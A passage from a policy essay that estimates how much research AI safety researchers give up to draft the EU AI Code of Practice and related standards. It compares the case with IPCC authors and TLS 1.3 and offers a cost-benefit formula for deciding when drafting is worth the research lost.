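But even when drafting is part of a salaried job, it takes time from other work. The people at the British institute who know enough to write a standard on testing models are largely the people who test them, so a month of drafting could easily mean a month less of testing. A government could avoid this by hiring more staff, but those with the right knowledge would mostly come from the same small pool of researchers. The paper concedes that most institutes would need wider mandates, more staff and more experience of standards work, which all depend on political will. Britain's institute, which the paper calls an international leader in AI safety, had no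 standards mandate at the time.

Political will has been the weakest point. The paper singled out the American institute as one that already had an official standards role, and a year later the government had renamed it and changed its priorities. The Berkeley team had its own funding, so it could keep its profile intact and extend it to agents. Researchers who rely entirely on officials to write the text risk losing it at the next election, but a text written outside government has no official standing at first.

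The institutes have had more success agreeing on measurement methods. According to NIST, their international network, which has replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement" and "evaluation", has published key practices and open questions on the subject. These fall well short of common safety thresholds, but institute staff could write them largely from their own research.

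## How much research does drafting displace?

Nobody appears to have measured how much research AI safety researchers give up to draft standards and codes, so any total is an estimate based mostly on guesses.

### An estimate of the hours

Just over 40 weeks passed between the opening plenary and the publication of the Code. A chair who worked on it for 10 to 20 hours in each of those weeks would have spent 400 to 800 hours, and the nine chairs who wrote the Safety and Security chapter would together have spent 3,600 to 7,200. A full-time researcher works about 1,800 hours a year, so the chapter would have taken two to four researcher-years.

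The weekly figure is the weakest part of this estimate. No chair has reported one, but the known workload gives a rough check. If the nine safety chairs had split the 354 submissions on the first draft evenly and spent half an hour on each, each chair would have had about 20 hours of reading in three weeks, or nearly seven hours a week, before any meetings or drafting. Many submissions must have dealt with copyright or transparency, but the chairs probably wanted more than one person to read the important ones. Peukert's log also shows about one outside meeting a week. An average of 10 hours a week looks low for the winter, and 20 may be too high for quieter months.

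Researchers other than the chairs also spent time on such texts. The table adds three other kinds of work and gives the assumptions behind each figure.

| Work | Assumptions | Hours | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine safety chairs of the Code | 40 weeks at 10 to 20 hours | 3,600 to 7,200 | 2 to 4 |
| Researchers' comments on the Code | one in ten of the 1,117 submissions in the first three rounds, at 20 hours each | about 2,200 | 1.2 |
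| Safety researchers on JTC 21 | ten people, one day a week for three years | about 11,000 | 6 |
| The Berkeley team's texts on risk management | $1,468,000 in grants, at $200,000 per researcher-year | about 13,200 | 7 |

The total is roughly 17 to 19 researcher-years over about six years. The count of ten people on JTC 21 is a guess, and the true number could easily be half or double that. The Berkeley figure has the best evidence because it starts from real grants, but a grant can also pay for someone who would otherwise have left the field. In that case, drafting displaces the research that the same money could have funded.

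The Code was the most visible of these projects but probably not the most time-consuming. Drafting it took ten months, whereas a standard can take three years or more. On these assumptions, a researcher who gives JTC 21 one day a week for three years spends about 1,100 hours on it, more than a Code chair spent at 20 hours a week.

### The total against the size of the field

The most detailed recent count of the field is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It estimates that the field has the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The author listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made "an intuitive guess" for each.

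Readers found that the list included one organisation twice, and one reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another noticed that the author's figures for past years rose with each revision, and inferred that the current figure might be 50% to 100% too low. The author gave other reasons for the revisions, including a change in the model, which now assumes that each organisation has always had as many staff as it has now.

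If the 1,100 figure is right, the field works nearly two million hours a year. The chairs' time on the safety chapter is between 0.2% and 0.4% of that, equivalent to less than one working day per person in the field. If 1,100 is an undercount, as one reader suspected, the share is smaller still. The whole table adds up to about three researcher-years a year, or 0.3%.

These percentages probably understate the loss, because the people who draft are more experienced than the average researcher in the field. AI safety organisations report a shortage of experienced researchers but have a large supply of junior ones. If only 100 people in the world knew enough about both dangerous capabilities and company practice to write the safety chapter, which is also a guess, the nine chairs used 2% to 4% of that group's total work for a year.

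The estimate also wrongly treats every hour of drafting as an hour of lost research. Some of the time came out of evenings, teaching, administration or other policy work. If only half of it came out of research, the nine chairs lost one to two researcher-years. Some drafting may also contribute to research, which would make the loss smaller still. The hours alone can't show how much research was lost, so it helps to look at what has happened to scientists elsewhere.

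### Scientists on standards committees

The closest evidence comes from Germany, where the economist Knut Blind and several co-authors have studied how standards work relates to publishing and patenting. In a regression analysis of more than 600 researchers at the Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing, a large public research institute, those who produced more high-quality scientific papers were less likely to sit on standards committees. Those who wrote more technical and industry-oriented papers took part in standards work more often.

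The analysis did not test whether researchers' output changed after they joined a committee. It assumed instead that their publishing influenced their decision to join. Its results therefore don't show that committee work crowds out good papers, though they may seem to at first.

Blind, Pohlisch and Zi (2018), in *Publishing, patenting, and standardization*, surveyed 129 researchers at the same institute about their motives and the barriers they faced. Publishing was a baseline activity there. Commercial motives drove patenting, while researchers worked on standards mainly because they cared about the work or enjoyed it. This fits the Code, whose chairs were unpaid volunteers. The finding also means that the people who join are unusual, and that some of them may be willing to do the work in their own time.

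In a study of German firms that were active in innovation, Blind and his co-authors found that 26% published, patented or helped develop standards, and that 22% of those did at least two of the three. They then tested whether combining two activities brought a firm more success with new products than the two would have brought separately. Patenting was a substitute for each of the others, so firms gained less from combining it with either. The study found no significant link between publishing and developing standards. But a firm can hire one person to publish and another to sit on committees, so this finding is weak evidence of how an individual divides a week.

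Blind and Fenton interviewed almost thirty of the authors whose papers standards cite most. They asked how the papers had come to be cited and what encouraged or hindered this, and discussed whether employers and funders could use such papers as a new measure of performance. If employers and funders did, a researcher could get credit for influencing a standard without joining its committee. Universities that count journal articles currently give little reward for being cited in a standard or for serving on its committee.

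The German results are hard to interpret because of selection: researchers who join standards committees may already publish at a different rate from those who don't. For example, one researcher at an institute might publish four papers a year, while a colleague who works on test methods publishes one and joins a committee that writes a standard for them. If both keep publishing at the same rate, the committee member will publish three fewer papers a year than the non-member, although committee work displaced none. Selection can also have the opposite effect. The AI Office picked its chairs for their expertise, so they would probably publish more than ordinary researchers even if drafting had reduced each chair's output by several papers.

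A better study would follow people before and after they joined and compare them with similar people who wanted to join but could not. The AI Office could identify this comparison group for the Code, because it knows who volunteered as a chair and was turned down. Nobody seems to have tried this, and with nine safety chairs the result would still be very uncertain.

### Authors of climate reports

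The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has relied on unpaid scientists for more than three decades. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), hundreds of experts "volunteer their time and expertise" as lead authors. In *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Tandon (2023) says each of them gives hundreds of hours. This is a description rather than a measurement, so a proper count of the hours is missing even for the IPCC.

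A report takes about three years to draft, so an author who spends, say, 600 hours on it works about four hours a week. The Code's chairs would have spent a similar total in 40 weeks, or about 15 hours a week. A researcher can fit four hours a week around a project, but 15 hours a week for most of a year usually means stopping one.

Climate authors report losing research time. An IPCC task group on gender surveyed 1,520 people, and 55% of the 533 who answered named lack of time as a barrier to taking part. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a French climate scientist who co-chaired the group assessing the physical science, told Tandon that she had worried she would be unable to continue her own research, and that "my fear turned true, in a way". She was glad to have done it but did not intend to do it again. Another co-chair, Debra Roberts, said that for people like her who work outside universities,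 employers often see the work as a distraction from their paid jobs.

In the same survey, 81% of respondents said that the work had improved their international reputation, 80% that they had made professional connections and 93% that they had learned from it. People who had a bad experience may have been less likely to reply. A better reputation doesn't itself produce research, though it can lead to grants and collaborators that make research easier later.

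*IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail on how drafters spend their time. Of the assessment report's 234 authors and editors, 152 replied. Many complained that they had to answer every review comment in writing, using spreadsheets, and some of the text had changed so much between drafts that their answers no longer applied. The editors of JTC 21's standards must also answer every comment in writing.

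Connors and colleagues write that between the 2007 and 2021 reports the climate literature grew by more than 500% and review comments by more than 260%, while author teams grew by only 140%. The last figure looks like a mistake, because Tandon counts 165 authors for the first report and 233 for the second, an increase of 41%. The percentages probably show the later number as a share of the earlier one, which would mean each author had nearly twice as many comments to deal with as in 2007. Some authors dropped out, and the others had to take on their work. Those who dropped out probably did not answer the survey, so it may understate the burden.

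Day and Meadows (2026) interviewed authors from all the working groups for *The Reality of IPCC Authors in the 6th Assessment Cycle*. They attribute part of the time pressure to the difficulty of summarising a large literature with colleagues around the world. The Code's chairs also had to do this, in much less time.

Climate authors have an advantage over people who write codes because they assess research and can publish parts of their work as review articles. In the survey by Connors and colleagues, 72% of those who answered the question said that reviews written by the scientific community had helped them with the assessment. The chairs of the Code had to turn evidence into obligations for companies, and journals rarely publish those.

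### Cryptographers and TLS 1.3

Drafting displaces much less research when researchers can publish their analysis of the draft. The best documented example is Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. With earlier versions, engineers finished the standard before researchers found the flaws, which were then hard to fix on millions of machines. For version 1.3, the working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, wanted the analysis done before anyone deployed the protocol.

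The working group published numbered drafts, and research teams tested them. A team would write a formal model of one draft, a mathematical description of every message the two sides can send. Software then searched for any sequence of messages that would let an attacker read a secret or impersonate someone. If it found one, the team told the working group, which could change the next draft. The team could then publish the model, the flaw and the fix.

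Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016) analysed the tenth draft of the protocol in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*. In October 2015 they warned the TLS working group's mailing list that letting users prove their identity when resuming an earlier session could allow an attack. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference in the field, accepted the paper for 2016. In February 2017 members of the same team reported that, in the eighteenth draft, the two sides of a connection could disagree about whether the user had proved their identity.

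In *A cryptographic analysis of the TLS 1.3 handshake protocol candidates*, Dowling, Fischlin and Günther examined early proposals for the opening exchange, in which the two sides agree on their keys, and commented on several design choices. After 18 drafts, the working group asked researchers to check the protocol before publication, and Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi wrote a paper in response. A 2016 slide deck, *TLS 1.3*, reports nine papers at a dedicated workshop, three at the IEEE symposium and at least three security proofs of working drafts, with more on the way.

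The work also changed the standard. In *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues analysed the twenty-first draft and described the three-year process as an "unprecedented joint design effort with the academic community". According to *It Takes a Village* (2025), a review of formal methods for protocols, their analysis revealed behaviour that weakened the authentication guarantees in some implementations, and it strongly influenced the final draft. The hours also counted towards a degree for one co-author, then a doctoral student, since at least two of the five publications in the thesis concern TLS.

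Most of these papers came from analysing drafts, and far fewer people wrote the text. The count leaves out anyone who spent the same three years answering emails and attending meetings without finding a flaw. So TLS 1.3 is good evidence that researchers can contribute to a standard and publish papers from that work, but much weaker evidence that drafting displaces none of their research.

It also depended on conditions that AI rules seldom meet. A proof or an attack is a new result that other researchers can check. Nobody can prove that a company's safeguards are "adequate", because the Code doesn't define the word. The nearest equivalent is a paper in which Stelling and colleagues compared the third draft with companies' published policies. Standards for testing language models, such as those under way in SC 42, probably offer more opportunities for research of this kind, since researchers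 can check whether a test gives the same result twice.

### What the chairs published

The Code's chairs kept publishing. Bengio chaired the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, and Privitera was its lead writer. It came out in January 2025, between the Code's second and third drafts. Reuel was the lead author of a study of AI benchmark quality that appeared in November 2024, the same month as the first draft. Since the Code came out, Peukert has written a journal article on the drafting process.

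Papers published during the drafting period are weak evidence of how much research drafting displaced, because papers appear months after the work behind them. Reuel's benchmark study must have been largely complete before the AI Office appointed her. Research that a chair did not do in the spring of 2025 would have been published in late 2025 or 2026, after the drafting was over. AI papers also tend to have many authors, so colleagues can cover for a busy co-author, whose publication list hardly changes even though the others have done more work.

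A proper check would count each chair's papers for two or three years before and after the drafting, note which ones they led, and do the same for comparable researchers who were not chairs. No such count appears to exist. A dip would not show that drafting was the cause, because several chairs were at career stages when people change jobs or finish degrees. Bengio publishes so much that a few lost papers would be hard to detect.

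### Five years of confidentiality

The chairs' confidentiality declaration, which runs until July 2030, makes it harder for them to turn their drafting work into research. They can still study the published drafts, as anyone else can.

The chairs can't easily use what only they saw. A chair might have wanted to write about what developers said a proper external evaluation would cost, or which wording of a requirement companies resisted and why. Researchers on AI governance have little evidence on such questions, and the chairs spent ten months collecting it. Peukert's article, which he wrote from public documents and his own experience, gives an idea of what chairs can still publish. It covers the procedure in detail but has much less on individual disputes.

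While TLS 1.3 was being drafted, a researcher could report a flaw to a public mailing list and submit a paper about it within months. A chair who waits for the declaration to expire will be writing about events from five years earlier, and the Code should have been reviewed at least twice by then. The AI Office could approve some publications sooner. Members of JTC 21 face similar limits on publishing.

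### Whose hour costs more

The delay matters most for junior researchers, who made up a third of the safety chairs. A postdoctoral researcher who joined in 2024 will probably apply for permanent posts before 2030, without being able to show much of what drafting taught them.

Drafting also takes up a larger share of a student's research time. A four-year doctorate at 1,800 hours a year is 7,200 hours, so 600 hours of drafting, the middle of the estimate, takes up about 8% of it. The same 600 hours is a little over 1% of the time available to someone with 25 years of research ahead. A student's funding also normally ends on a fixed date, and the papers they don't write might have led to a first job. A professor usually has a group that keeps working, and may be able to make time by leaving a committee rather than dropping an experiment.

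Drafting may sometimes set research back more when a senior researcher does it than when a student does. A professor who supervises ten people can slow all of them down by being absent, and Masson-Delmotte's account suggests that a large enough role displaces even a senior researcher's own work. A student may also gain more from being named on a document that the whole field reads, because they are less well known. A student whose thesis is about AI regulation would have needed to do some of the reading anyway, but for one who builds evaluations, 600 hours is about four months of full-time work outside their research.

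## When is drafting worth more than the research given up?

Drafting is worth a safety researcher's time only if it does more good than the research it displaces. The main arguments that it often does predate the Code. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, urged AI researchers to join standards committees, and O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung repeated the call in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anderljung later followed the advice as a vice-chair of the Code.

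### The case for drafting

A safety method that one laboratory invents protects people only from that laboratory's models, unless something makes others adopt it. Cihon's best evidence that standards can get others to adopt such methods comes from other fields. An ISO cybersecurity standard had spread to firms in nearly 160 countries. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, although certifying one facility could cost over $100,000. It did most for middle-tier firms that did not compete on being green, and the equivalent in AI might be developers without large safety teams. These figures don't measure pollution, and Cihon notes that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems.

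Cihon also explains where researchers are needed. Some standards need no enforcement because following them benefits the company. A phone that follows the common protocol, for example, can call more people. Other standards burden a company for the benefit of outsiders, so each company does better by ignoring them whatever the rest do. Those need a regulator, customers or public pressure to enforce them. Safety in basic research and development is the hardest case because customers never see it, and Cihon expected no enforced standard there without a concerted effort by AI researchers. He thought researchers didn't need to work on standards for self-driving cars, since no company wants a standard that endangers its own customers.

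The second argument is that drafting needs to start early. O'Keefe and colleagues write that in the United States, safety experts usually converge on good practices, standards bodies formalise some of them, and regulators then refer to the resulting standards. They warn against assuming that anyone can "tack on" standardisation once researchers have found solutions, since suitable committees and contacts would take years to build. Cihon also argued for starting early, because standards become more political as more money depends on them. In 2018, for example, the American government blocked a takeover of the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly for fear of giving China more say over 5G standards.

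Third, if researchers stay away, others will write the text. When Microsoft wanted ISO to adopt its Open XML document format, it placed its experts on several national committees, which then influenced the discussion at ISO. Cihon also cites the American machine tool industry, which did not try to influence global standards and declined, while German and Italian competitors took part and stayed strong. That example is weak because many other things could explain the decline.

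The value of a safety researcher's participation depends on who would otherwise take the seat. The AI Office had other volunteers for the Code, so if one safety researcher had declined to be a chair, another independent expert would probably have taken the role. On JTC 21, a researcher's absence leaves company experts as a larger share of the participants. The case for drafting is therefore stronger for standards committees, even though each member has less control over the wording.

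In a comment on the forum post, Cihon added that standards seldom influence the most advanced developers and mostly raise the minimum by spreading the leaders' practices to everyone else. Another commenter thought standards might do harm, because a developer would have to go beyond any standard to be safe, and a standard could slow the responsible companies while the least responsible one ignored it and won the race. The Code partly addresses both points, since it applies directly to the leading developers and the duties behind it bind even companies that refuse to sign. But it doesn't cover a developer that keeps its models off the European market.

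O'Keefe and colleagues did not think drafting was always worth the research given up. In a footnote they wrote that safety researchers' time is "very valuable, and they should not reallocate it lightly".

### Nobody agrees which safeguards work

Writing rules is hard to justify if experts don't know what the rules should say. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list what remains unsettled at each stage of risk management. They found a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus", and they think some emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management.

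The difficulty starts at the first stage, when a company has to say what its system is for. The maker of an infusion pump can list its uses and the likely mistakes, but a developer of a general-purpose model has to foresee misuse that depends on how people prompt the model and which tools they connect to it. The methods for this are still immature. Ziosi and one of her co-authors, James Gealy, write such rules themselves, and nine months after the Code came out they were still listing the questions that any such rules have to leave open.

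Experts agree on more than this suggests, though mainly on procedure. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of systemic risk, and eight measures stood out.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work (lowest and highest of the four risks) |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
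| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of how the company tests | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Risk committees, internal audit and similar structures | 59–79% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |
| Filtering dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

Only the last is a technical safeguard. The others are rules about who checks the company and who has to be told. A drafter can write those rules before anyone knows which safeguards work best, as the chairs of the Code largely did.

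The survey has weaknesses. Only six of the 76 experts came from industry, and all 76 rated the measures assuming that the law required them and competent regulators oversaw them. Three of the survey's six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The ratings are also untested opinions about what would work.

Disagreement can also make things harder for the product instead of weakening the rule. If a committee can't agree on any way to show that a type of system is safe, it can publish a standard that gives those systems no route to compliance. A company with one would then have to persuade the regulator by other means.

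Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that the problem is more basic than missing evidence. Safety belongs to a whole system, including its users and their instructions, so nobody can certify a model as safe in isolation. A highly accurate face recognition system can help a government persecute people, while a fallible weather model can be safe in aviation because pilots know how to respond when it is wrong. He concludes that product safety standards will "never be sufficient" on their own. But he also suggests the Code, then in draft, as one place for broader measures, so his argument is a reason for researchers to help write a different kind of text, not to stay away.

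### Early rules can freeze weak methods

A rule written too early can oblige everyone to use a poor method. O'Keefe and colleagues list a built-in preference for uniformity over experiment among the drawbacks of standards. Early standards have already caused difficulty in AI. The main international standards on risk and management systems, both from 2023, mostly address narrow systems. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most of the drafting took place before general-purpose models emerged.

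Tests become outdated even faster than management rules. In 2019 Cihon suggested that GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, might become as influential a benchmark as ImageNet had been for image recognition. Models matched non-expert humans on GLUE about a year after its release. A standard can take three years to develop, so one that included GLUE from the first draft would have been published after the test had stopped being useful.

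Drafters can avoid this by requiring a company to test well without naming the test, and by revising the text often. ISO has a formal procedure for updating standards, the Code has regular reviews, and O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a standard is quicker to change than a law. But a requirement that doesn't name the test is vaguer, which makes a breach harder to prove.

This answer works better for the Code than for harmonised standards, because the standards are supposed to contain reproducible tests. A committee can put the procedure in the standard and the test methods in a separate technical specification, which it can replace without reopening the standard. This is feasible, since SC 42 is already writing its document on benchmarking language models as a technical specification.

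### Researchers can lend legitimacy to diluted texts

Writing as chair of JTC 21, Hallensleben (2025) argued in *Generative AI and international standardization* that standards get their legitimacy from including all stakeholders and reaching consensus, though he conceded that there are limits in practice. If he is right, a safety researcher's attendance adds to the committee's legitimacy even when it rejects all her comments. Gardhouse and colleagues found that both the Code and the standards for high-risk AI leave companies considerable discretion in how they comply. A company can use that discretion in its own favor and still say that independent experts helped write its rules, which makes it harder for other researchers to call the rules weak.

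Whether this is a good reason to refuse depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the Code had failed, the Commission could have imposed common rules under the Act, and these would have bound Meta as well as the signatories. The case for walking out depends on those rules being stricter. They could have been, but officials would have written them late, under pressure from the same companies and with less expert help. The objection is stronger when a researcher stays after it is clear that nothing she wants will stay in the text.

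She could also take part and then say publicly where the text falls short. That is difficult in Europe, because confidentiality rules cover both the Code's chairs and committee members. California has used independent experts more openly. The working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) published its draft in March 2025 and received over 60 submissions. Its final report summarized the feedback and explained how the group had used it, so readers can judge whether the experts gave way. However, the report is advice to legislators, and companies usually fight harder over binding rules.

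### Politics can delay the law

Legislators can postpone a law after a researcher gets a clause into a standard that supports it. The Digital Omnibus, for example, delayed the rules for high-risk AI in sensitive uses by 16 months. If a clause in the risk management standard would have been useful for four years before better methods replaced it, and those methods still arrive on schedule, the delay removes a third of the clause's value. A change of government can remove more, as the American institutes found in 2025.

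Some of the influence survives, as it did when Texas law took up NIST's profile on generative AI. The Code's drafters lost nothing to this delay, because it did not change the duties for general-purpose models. The Omnibus is also an argument for drafting, since late standards were one reason for the postponement. Additional capable people on the committees a few years earlier might have reduced the lateness, though it would probably have taken many of them.

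### A formula for the choice

These arguments pull in different directions, so it helps to put the choice in numbers. Drafting is worth more than the research given up if

**p × e × V > h × (1 − c)**

- *p* is the chance that your presence changes a clause, compared with whoever would have been there instead.
- *e* is the chance that companies or regulators apply the clause.
- *V* is the clause's worth, measured as the number of hours of safety research that would do as much good.
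- *h* is the number of hours you spend.
- *c* is the share of those hours that also yields research.

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the research lost. Dividing both sides by *p* × *e* gives the smallest *V* that justifies the work. Both cases below are illustrative, and all their inputs are assumed.

| | Chair of the Code | Commenter on a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent, *h* | 600 | 15 |
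| Share that also yields research, *c* | 0.25 | 0 |
| Research hours lost | 450 | 15 |
| Chance of changing a clause, *p* | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Chance that the clause is applied, *e* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *V* must exceed | 9,000 hours (5 researcher-years) | 15,000 hours (8.3 researcher-years) |

The chair's 600 hours are the middle of the range estimated earlier. A *c* above zero is reasonable because people who write standards also publish on them. *Safety frameworks and standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' safety frameworks with international risk management standards, and several of its 23 authors are active in drafting. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* describes how Gealy edits standards while his organisation, SaferAI, models how new AI systems could worsen cyberattacks. The Code's confidentiality rules are a reason not to set *c* much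 higher for a chair.

A clause must be more valuable to justify the commenter's time than the chair's, because the commenter gives up a thirtieth as much research but has only a fiftieth of the chair's chance of changing anything.

If the Code's requirement for outside evaluation led ten companies each to pay for 500 extra hours of outside testing a year, that would total 10,000 hours in the two years before the next review. That would be just enough to meet the 9,000 hours needed, assuming an hour of such testing is worth an hour of research. The chairs' abandoned target for exploratory safety research would have been worth far more, since it came to 90,000 hours a year at a company with 500 researchers. For a gain that large, a combined chance (*p* × *e*) of one in 200 would have justified a chair's 450 lost hours. So a drafter's time can be better spent on an ambitious clause than on a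 small one that will probably succeed, even if the ambitious clause will probably fail.

### Which input matters most

The formula only multiplies or divides by *p*, *e* and *h*, so halving *p* raises the bar exactly as much as halving *e* or doubling *h*. The three inputs differ in how uncertain they are. The table changes one input at a time in the chair's case and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Range | *V* must exceed |
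|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.02 to 0.5 | 45,000 down to 1,800 hours |
| *e* | 0.25 to 0.9 | 18,000 down to 5,000 hours |
| *h* | 400 to 800 | 6,000 up to 12,000 hours |
| *c* | 0 to 0.5 | 12,000 down to 6,000 hours |

The chance of changing a clause, *p*, matters most. Reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of 25, while counting a chair's hours exactly would reduce the uncertainty by a factor of two at most. *V*, which all these thresholds have to be compared with, is probably as uncertain as *p*.

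The number of submissions gives a rough check on the commenter's *p*. If each of the 1,117 submissions in the first three rounds had a 0.002 chance of changing a clause, together they would have changed about two. That looks low given how much the text changed between drafts, although many submissions made the same points and the chairs would have thought of some changes themselves. If comments decided 20 clauses, the average *p* would be about 0.018 and the bar would fall from 15,000 hours to about 1,700. *p* varies widely around the average, because the fortieth person to make a point adds almost nothing, while someone with test results that nobody else has could have a much higher *p*.

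A comment is also more likely to make a difference when there are fewer of them. The California working group received about a sixth as many submissions as the chairs did on their first draft. If the same number of comments made a difference in each case, a comment in California was nearly six times as likely to be one of them, and the bar would be about 2,500 hours. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is not binding, and if that lowered *e* from 0.5 to 0.1, the bar would go back up to about 12,500 hours.

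### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is the chance that a drafter makes a text worse. Suppose the chair also has a 3% chance of adding a clause that does as much harm as a good one does good, such as one requiring companies' safety staff to write reports that nobody reads. The net chance of improvement falls from 10% to 7%, and the bar rises from 9,000 hours to about 12,900.

The formula also covers only one clause at a time, which understates what a chair can do. A chair with a one in ten chance of changing each of ten clauses needs those clauses to be worth only 900 hours each on average. This is the main reason the chair's case is better than it looks. Most commenters address a few points at most.

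The formula leaves out some things that are harder to quantify, including the harm of lending legitimacy to a weak text and the contacts and knowledge of regulation that a drafter takes back to research. It treats all hours as equal, although the first 15 hours on a draft probably achieve more than the last 15 of 600. It also ignores the option of paying someone else to draft. In December 2023, AI Standards Lab advertised for analysts at $25 to $35 an hour to turn existing safety research into text for JTC 21. A researcher paid $200,000 a year costs about $111 an hour, roughly three to four times as much.

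### What research automation changes

AI systems now do some alignment research, which is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. This could raise or lower the value of a researcher's hour, and the multipliers below are guesses that illustrate how.

If AI tools let a researcher do twice as much in an hour, each hour of drafting displaces twice as much research. The chair's 450 lost hours become 900 at the old rate, and the bar doubles to 18,000. But the tools may keep working without her. If they still produced 70% of her output while she was in meetings, she would lose only 270 old-rate hours and the bar would fall to 5,400. The result depends on how much the tools need her to choose experiments and check results. As long as they need her for most of that, automation increases the research lost per hour of drafting.

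AI tools speed up drafting as well as research. A chair who used them to sort and summarise submissions might need 300 hours instead of 600, which would cancel a doubling of research speed. But commenters have the same tools. If everyone can produce a long, competent submission in an afternoon, chairs will receive many more of them, and each will be less likely to change anything. Original evidence will then be worth more relative to well-written opinion.

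The effect on *V* is also mixed. In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues sort open problems into those where scientists disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on the answer but companies have not put it into practice. Faster research mostly helps with the first kind. If AI systems help settle more of those questions, companies will have more proven methods still to adopt, and a clause requiring them to do so becomes more valuable. Faster progress also makes clauses go out of date sooner, and a clause that lasts one year instead of two is worth about half as much. For example, Gealy has discussed how benchmarks saturate, meaning that models score so highly that the test no longer separates them.

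Whether the research can wait may have the largest effect. A researcher can postpone many experiments, but she can't comment on the next review of the Code after it closes. If she expects to be three times as productive in two years, the 450 hours of research she puts off now will take 150 hours then, and the bar for drafting falls to 3,000. Postponing doesn't work for research that other work depends on. Someone studying how to check the results of automated alignment research should probably not put it off to work on a standard or code, because in the meantime errors that nobody knows how to catch would spread through everything the systems produce.

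## Which researchers are best placed to do this work?

The person who knows most about a subject may be the wrong person to write rules for it, because she may give up the most research by doing so. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, a task should go to whoever gives up least to do it, even if someone else would do it better.

Suppose Ada is both the best evaluator in the field and its best drafter. In 100 hours she can run ten evaluations of dangerous capabilities or write four good clauses. In that time her colleague Ben can run two evaluations or write two clauses. Ada and Ben each have 100 hours, and a code needs two clauses.

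| Who writes the two clauses | Ada's evaluations | Ben's evaluations | Total evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, in 50 hours | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Ben, in 100 hours | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A clause costs Ada two and a half evaluations but costs Ben only one, so Ben should do the writing.

The example assumes that Ben's clauses are as good as Ada's. If he is likely to make mistakes, Ada can spend five hours checking his draft. She would complete half an evaluation less, but they would still be well ahead. If there is plenty of useful drafting left and each further clause is worth more than two and a half evaluations, Ada should draft as well. She should also draft if the companies involved would listen to her and ignore Ben.

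### Five groups of possible drafters

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and people within each group differ a great deal.

| Group | Skill | Cost of an hour | Independence | Staying power | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior academics | deep knowledge of one subject | high | high, unless companies fund them | low, because they hold other posts | high |
| Doctoral students and early-career researchers | current technical knowledge, little committee experience | moderate for the field, high for them | fairly high, but many will want jobs at AI companies | ends with a degree or contract | low without a sponsor |
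| Full-time standards staff at nonprofits | procedure and drafting | low | depends on the funder | high while the grant lasts | good in Europe, worse at ISO |
| Government institute staff | testing models | high | no commercial interest, but ministers set priorities | lasts until priorities change | high |
| Employees of AI companies | how companies build and release models | high for safety teams | low | high, since the employer pays | high, but not as chairs of the Code |

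The Commission had reason to want independent academics in charge. Zenner and Kutterer, in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, recall that many auditors thought the EU's 2018 code on disinformation let companies do too little. After a stern review, the Commission pressed the companies into appointing an independent academic as chair. (Zenner ran the office of Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, and Kutterer is a consultant who also advises SaferAI.)

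Senior academics have little time, however. When Bengio became a chair, he was already running the research institute Mila, directing a second Montréal research body and co-directing a programme at a third, according to the Commission's biographies, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024). He was also chairing the international report on AI safety. He has since become co-chair of a 40-member scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Someone this busy can lend a text authority and settle the hardest questions, but others presumably have to do much of the reading. Senior academics are therefore better suited to a short project with capable deputies than to a standards committee that meets for three years.

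Early-career researchers can do that reading, and some are closer to current experiments than their professors. But the work takes a larger share of their research time. They will also soon need jobs, and AI developers are among the biggest employers in the field, so a student may help draft rules for a company and apply to it a year later. In its call for chairs, the European AI Office asked about present interests but did not mention later employment. The best candidates are probably those whose thesis is already about regulation or standards, as Ziosi's postdoctoral work was.

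Full-time standards staff give up the least research, and they learn procedures that other newcomers have to pick up while drafting, but they are hard to fund. ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025) explains that companies treat the hours their experts spend on standards as an investment, because the resulting standards help them sell products. Nonprofits have no such products to sell, so they can take part only with dedicated funding. An internal ISO assessment found that participants representing consumer interests made up less than 1% of those recorded in its technical bodies.

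These staff also have weaker access outside Europe. An organisation that wants to join ISO committees directly must apply to each one separately, and the committee's national members vote on the application, with no deadline. Some ISO and IEC committees have rejected the trade unions' confederation, the small businesses' association and ECOS. This gives safety nonprofits another reason to go through a national mirror committee.

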